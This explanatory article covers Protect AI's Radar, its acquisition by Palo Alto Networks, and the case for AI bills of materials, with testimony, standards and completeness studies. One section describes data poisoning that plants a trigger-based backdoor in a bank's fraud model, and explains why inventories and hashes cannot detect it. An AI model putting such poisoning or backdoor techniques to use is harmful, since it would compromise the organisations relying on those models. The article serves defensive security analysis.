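Protect AI changed how it described Radar in 2024, as it built and bought other tools. In May, it began to present Radar as AI security posture management (AI-SPM), the market category for products that find an organisation's AI assets and report their security risks. By August, it was using that label for the whole platform. Protect AI said that it had gone from one product to five within a year. Its funding announcement described Guardian and Layer, a monitor for language models, before listing Radar and Sightline under "additional services". The fifth product, later called Recon, attacks a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses and came from SydeLabs, a start-up that Protect AI had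 just acquired.

*The Platform for AI and ML Security*, Protect AI's brochure for the five products, describes Radar in two lines as a tool that inventories datasets, models, pipelines and applications, and enforces policies so that a customer's AI complies with regulation. In February 2025, Protect AI still listed Radar, last among its products.

On 28 April 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it would buy Protect AI and use its technology in Prisma AIRS, an AI security platform it introduced the same day. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks To Acquire Protect AI For Deeper Push Into AI-SPM* presented posture management as the purpose of the deal. Neither company disclosed the price. GeekWire's sources put it "north of $500 million", and CRN mentioned earlier reports of up to $700 million.

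Palo Alto Networks' annual report says it completed the purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025 for $634.5 million, of which $607.4 million was cash and the rest was share awards for Protect AI's employees. Palo Alto Networks (2025) valued the technology behind all of Protect AI's products at $70 million, about 11% of the price. It recorded $515.8 million as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to specific assets, and attributed this mainly to the staff and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses.

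Palo Alto Networks put no separate value on Protect AI's customers in its accounts, but it valued the customer relationships that came with IBM's QRadar, a much older security product, at $464 million. This suggests that it paid for Protect AI mostly to get its people and what they might build next. Protect AI may still have had more than a few customers, because Palo Alto Networks also put no separate value on the customers of three other start-ups it bought.

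### What survives in Prisma AIRS

Swanson became the vice president in charge of the Prisma AIRS product. In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said version 2.0 completed the integration of Protect AI. The announcement listed three modules (AI Agent Security, AI Red Teaming and AI Model Security) and didn't mention Radar. Judging by what they do, AI Red Teaming was probably developed from Recon and AI Model Security from Guardian.

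Several of Radar's functions have counterparts in the 2026 product:

| Radar function | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory across platforms | AI Discovery | Searches cloud accounts instead of recording pipeline runs |
| AI-BOM for each model | "List of ingredients" in AI Model Security | Appears to come from a scan of the model |
| Policy engine | Rules in AI Model Security | Can block a model's deployment or only raise an alert |
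| Model scanning | AI Model Security | Similar purpose |
| A saved AI-BOM for every run | None described | – |

Palo Alto Networks introduced AI Discovery, the newest of these, in August 2026 (*New Features*, 2026). It lists the models, datasets and AI agents (programs that use AI to carry out tasks) in a customer's Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts, and shows which depend on which. It gets this information from Cortex Cloud, a separate Palo Alto product. At launch, only Prisma AIRS customers in the Americas could use it. Cortex Cloud also has its own "AI bill of materials" view, which Palo Alto Networks' *AI-SPM Update* describes as covering the AI software packages that developers use.

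This approach partly fixes Radar's main weakness. AI Discovery can list a model in the bank's cloud account even if nobody added any code to its pipeline, although it would still miss the one on the analyst's laptop. It also doesn't appear to show how a model was made, so the bank couldn't use it to find out that fraud-v2 came from a run with rowloader 2.1 in April.

AI Model Security keeps more of the original idea. Its bill of materials covers a model's architecture, training datasets, licences and software dependencies. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security* describes rules on provenance, dependencies and versions for models that a company builds itself. But a model's weights don't normally identify its training data, so the scanner presumably has to get the datasets' names from documentation supplied with the model. Radar was supposed to record them during training, which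 is more reliable if the engineers set it up properly.

Prisma AIRS 3.0, released in March 2026, also shifted the product's focus to AI agents. According to Converge Digest's *Palo Alto Networks Expands AI Security Stack*, it looks for them in cloud services, in browsers and on employees' own machines.

Radar is probably no longer sold as a separate product. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS* documentation doesn't list it among the components. Protect AI's product page still has a "Book a Demo" button, and the $1 listing on AWS Marketplace is still up, but companies often leave such pages up after they stop selling a product. Neither company appears to have announced that Radar was ending, or what would happen to the records customers had saved in it.

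## The campaign for an AI bill of materials and what an inventory can do

Protect AI wanted the AI-BOM to become a national standard as well as a product. On 12 December 2023, less than five months after the company announced Radar, Swanson testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security. The hearing was about how CISA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, should help secure AI.

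### The 2023 testimony

Swanson told the members they probably wouldn't eat a slice of a cake whose baker, ingredients and recipe were unknown. He then asked whether anyone could supply a full inventory of the machine-learning models in any company or agency, including the ingredients, the recipe and the people involved, if the committee requested one. "Likely not," he said, according to the official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM Consulting made a similar point at the same hearing, saying that CISA needed to know which applications used AI.

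Swanson warned that this lack of oversight could lead to an incident like SolarWinds. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds's network-management software, and that thousands of customers, including US agencies, had installed it. The comparison supports only part of his argument, because the compromised update was a genuine SolarWinds release and a customer's inventory would have listed it as such. But once the attack became public, an agency with a good inventory could have checked within minutes whether it ran the software.

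In his written statement, *Testimony of Ian Swanson* (2023), he made three recommendations:

1. Create an "MLBOM standard" with NIST and other government bodies. It would cover the data, algorithms and training processes that, in his view, SBOMs don't cover adequately.
2. Invest in the security of the open-source software behind AI, partly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws.
3. Keep consulting start-ups, and not only large companies.

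All three would have helped Protect AI, a start-up that sold AI-BOMs and ran the bug-bounty programme huntr. Swanson also wanted makers and users of AI to be "required" to manage its risks, and he told Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, that the country needed to "use and require" a bill of materials for machine learning. A legal requirement would have created a market for Radar, so Swanson was not a neutral witness, though that doesn't make his advice wrong.

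Luttrell doubted that anyone could gather so much data. Swanson replied that it was possible and that "software from my company and others" could already index models and create the inventories. He gave no figures on how well the software worked. When Luttrell asked how to share this with a flower shop in Magnolia, Texas, Swanson said it was a challenge they would have to work on.

Swanson's written statement cites a study by the software company Synopsys for the claim that nearly 80% of AI, analytics and big-data systems use open-source software, but at the hearing he said that 80% of the components in AI were open source. These claims differ because a system with one open-source library among a hundred parts counts fully towards the first figure.

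The main disagreement was over whether AI needed its own standard. Garbarino opened the hearing by saying that AI is software at its core and CISA should fit it into existing efforts instead of creating new ones. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, praised CISA for already doing this with SBOMs. So neither party's leader on the subcommittee seemed eager for a separate standard, even before Swanson spoke.

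Garbarino later sent Swanson written questions, including one about whether NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks was enough to keep AI secure. The published record contains no answers from Swanson.

### The claim to be first

The idea of an AI-BOM and a public format for it both existed before Radar, so the claim that Protect AI introduced the industry's first AI-BOM is too broad.

In May 2022, seven months before Protect AI came out of stealth, Andrew Lohn testified to two other House subcommittees about the AI supply chain. Lohn was a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn urged Congress to consider asking agencies for a prioritised list of their AI systems and the resources used to build them. He thought the list would be easier to make and maintain if agencies also collected SBOMs for the software they bought or built. This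 is close to the inventory Swanson asked about 19 months later, although Lohn didn't propose a new kind of document. (He also compared AI developers to bakers, who rarely grow their own grain.)

The format came from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, which runs an open standard for bills of materials called CycloneDX. Version 1.5 introduced the "ML-BOM", a way to describe machine-learning models. OWASP dates that version to June 2023, the month before Protect AI announced Radar on 26 July.

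Radar may still have been the first commercial product to generate an AI-BOM each time a pipeline ran, since a format isn't a product. This narrower claim depends on when other companies' tools came out and how much of Radar worked in July 2023.

### How CycloneDX describes a model

A CycloneDX file is usually JSON, like a notebook. This sample describes fraud-v3, the invented bank model that engineers trained in May from fraud-v2:

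```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "fraud-v3",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "fraud-v2" }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
          "task": "classification",
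          "datasets": [
            {
              "type": "dataset",
              "name": "payments-april",
              "sensitiveData": ["card numbers"]
            }
          ]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": ["Not tested on business accounts"]
        }
      }
    },
    { "type": "library", "name": "rowloader", "version": "2.2" }
  ]
}
```

The list of components contains a model and an ordinary software library. The model's `pedigree` names the earlier model it came from, and its `modelCard` records how the model was trained, on what data, what it does and where it may fail. Version 1.5 also added a "formulation" section, which can record the steps used to build, train or deploy a system.

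If the bank kept a file like this for every run, it could make both of the searches in the rowloader example.

Nearly all of these fields are optional, and the file would still be valid CycloneDX if someone deleted the whole `modelCard`. Validation doesn't check whether the values are true. If an engineer trained the model on March's payments but typed `payments-april`, the file would still pass.

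### Standards and guidance in 2026

CycloneDX is now an international standard. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7, which OWASP released in October 2025, and its scope includes machine-learning models. OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* announced the next version, a much larger one, for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Each conclusion in a file would name whoever reached it and give the method, the evidence and a level of confidence. A supplier and an auditor could record opposite conclusions in the same file. False entries would still be possible, but readers could better judge which entries to trust.

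SPDX, the Linux Foundation's rival format, added separate profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. Companies can therefore choose between two open formats, neither owned by a vendor.

Governments have mostly followed Garbarino's preference and extended the SBOM. CISA took this position in 2023, before or soon after Swanson's testimony. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, "including data". The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies outlined an "SBOM for AI" in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Germany's BSI and its partners. Their experts then worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026.

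The result, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026, sorts the fields into seven clusters:

| Cluster | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The bill of materials itself, including its author, date and digital signature |
| System-level properties | The whole AI system, including its parts and how data moves between them |
| Models | Each model's identity, origin, training and limitations |
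| Dataset properties | The data used over the model's life |
| Infrastructure | The physical and virtual equipment the system needs |
| Security properties | The cybersecurity measures that protect it |
| Key performance indicators | Measures of performance |

This is broader than Swanson's proposal in some ways. For example, the system cluster can include outside services that the AI calls and the protocols that AI agents use to communicate with each other. A bank that rents a language model from another company could record the connection even if it knew little about how the supplier had trained the model.

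Like the G7 elements, the general SBOM guidance that CISA and its partners published on 29 July 2026 creates no legal requirement. It raised the number of minimum data fields from 7 to 17, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

Governments have therefore adopted much of the content Swanson wanted, but as an addition to the SBOM and without the requirement he called for. The G7 and CISA documents don't attribute any of this to Protect AI. CISA's 2023 position and CycloneDX 1.5 suggest that much the same would have happened without his testimony.

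Other organisations now offer tools that make AI-BOMs, so a company that wants a basic inventory no longer has to buy one from a specialist. OWASP has a free generator that produces CycloneDX files for models on Hugging Face. In 2025, Snyk added an experimental command that creates a CycloneDX AI-BOM for a Python project.

### Clean data and hidden backdoors

The strongest security argument for an inventory is that it speeds up searches like the bank's for models built with rowloader 2.1. It saves more time when a firm has more models, and a firm with only three could do the search without one by making a few phone calls.

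An inventory is much less useful before anyone knows there is a problem. Suppose an attacker pays a worker to mislabel some of the bank's training data so that the model approves any payment with a certain reference code. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. The AI-BOM would correctly list the dataset, its source and its hash. The hash would match the dataset because the bank computed it after the worker had changed the labels.

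Downloaded models have the same problem. A hash can show that the bank received the file its supplier published, but not whether the supplier built in a backdoor. Lohn told Congress in 2022 that there was "no good way" to know whether a downloaded model had a backdoor. Detection methods may have improved since then, but they involve testing the model or examining its weights, and an AI-BOM does neither.

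Lohn also said that backdoors can survive when someone adapts a model for a new task. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, every company that fine-tuned it has to assume its own version is affected, and many may not remember which base model they used. The inventory's `pedigree` field can help them find the models derived from it, although the inventory can't detect the backdoor in the base model itself.

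### ShadowRay as a test

Protect AI has cited the ShadowRay attacks as a warning about AI security, so they are a fair test of what its inventory could have done. Ray, an open-source program developed by the company Anyscale, spreads AI work across many machines. It ran jobs submitted over a network without requiring a password, so anyone who could reach the right port could run code on those machines.

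Security researchers reported this in 2023, and it received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale disputed the entry, arguing that Ray was meant to run only inside a strictly controlled network, so the lack of a password was a design decision and not a vulnerability. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent about seven months breaking into Ray servers exposed to the internet. They stole passwords and access keys, and used the victims' expensive processors to mine cryptocurrency.

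An AI-BOM that included the training software would have listed Ray and its version. On the day Oligo published its report, a company could have run one search to find every pipeline that used Ray. This would have been especially useful to a security team that had never heard of Ray.

But the search wouldn't have shown which systems were in danger. A Ray server behind a firewall and one open to the whole internet would both appear as:

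```
ray   2.8.0   Anyscale
```

The G7's newer fields come closer, since they cover a system's input and output endpoints and its security measures. But they would help only if the person filling them in knew the port was open, and the victims presumably didn't.

A scan for known CVEs could easily have missed the flaw too. Oligo reported that many scanners didn't flag it because of its disputed status. The CVE entry also lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a scanner that matched those versions exactly would not have flagged version 2.9, which still accepted jobs without a password. NB Defense gets its CVE results from Trivy, so it would have found the flaw only if Trivy's database listed it for the installed version of Ray.

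Even a correct alert would have been confusing, because the usual advice is to install the fixed version and there wasn't one. The remedy was to close the port. After the attacks, Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a Ray cluster was reachable from outside. This kind of test on the running system finds the problem directly, and an inventory is useful mainly for deciding where to run it.

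### How complete AI-BOMs are

These uses all depend on reasonably complete and accurate records, and the largest study so far found big gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, started with 2.9 million public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's generator on each model and used its built-in score, which is out of 100.

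The generator divides the fields into five categories. In each, it multiplies the share of fields present by the category's weight. The averages in the study work out like this:

```
required CycloneDX fields   100.0% × 20  =  20.0
metadata                     40.0% × 20  =   8.0
basic facts about the model  81.8% × 20  =  16.4
model card                   19.5% × 30  =   5.9
links to other sources       68.0% × 10  =   6.8

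total before penalties                      57.0
```

The generator then deducts a percentage for missing important fields. The average final score was 54.3, and the best models reached only 68.7. These scores are inflated, because every record earned 20 points just for having the fields that make it a CycloneDX file. The model card, the category that matters most for AI, was the emptiest.

The results for individual fields are more informative than the overall score:

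| Field | Share of AI-BOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |

If a popular dataset turned out to be poisoned, a search of these records would miss any affected model among the 61% that list no data. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

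The generator probably caused some of these gaps. It recorded no stated purpose for any of nearly 98,000 models, which is hard to believe because intended use is a standard part of a model card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. But documentation clearly matters too, since 65% of models that linked to a research paper listed a dataset, compared with 35% of the others.

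A smaller industrial trial had a similar result. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how a large multinational software organisation tested a proposed AI-BOM format between June and September 2024. For models from other companies, automatic searches of websites and services such as Hugging Face filled in 40% of the fields. Someone would have to find the rest by hand or ask the supplier, who might not answer.

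Recording the facts during training, as Radar was supposed to do, should work better. *AIGen* (2026) tested this approach on eight open-source projects, using a tool that collected data from training runs with MLflow and wrote descriptions in SPDX with a small language model. The researchers rated 59% of the 124 resulting fields as perfect and another 32% as good, with only minor omissions. The other 9% had substantial gaps or factual errors. These results are encouraging, but the sample was very small and the researchers rated their own tool's output.

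This approach also works only for models that a company trains itself. If the bank fine-tunes a downloaded model, it can record its own work in detail, but it depends on the supplier for records of everything that happened earlier.

Completeness is also easier to measure than accuracy. Erfan and colleagues counted whether a dataset was listed, but didn't check whether the developers had used it. Research on ordinary SBOMs gives some reason to worry about accuracy. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared the output of several SBOM tools with the correct answers and found that every tool was less than 20% accurate at identifying suppliers and licences. An AI-BOM needs those fields too, and they are much simpler than the history of a training dataset.
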